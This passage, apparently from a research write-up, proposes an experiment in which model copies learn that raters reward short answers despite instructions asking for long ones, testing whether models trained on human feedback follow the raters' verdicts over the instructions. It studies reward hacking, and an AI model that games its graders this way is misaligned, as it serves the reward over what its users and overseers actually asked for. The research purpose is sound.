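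The documents described an automated code grader, so the results don't show whether a model trained on human verdicts would follow its raters in the same way. The method could be adapted to find out. One copy of a model could learn that raters reward short answers although their instructions ask for long ones, and another could learn the reverse. If the copies followed the raters, that would be evidence that training on human feedback favours the verdicts over the instructions.
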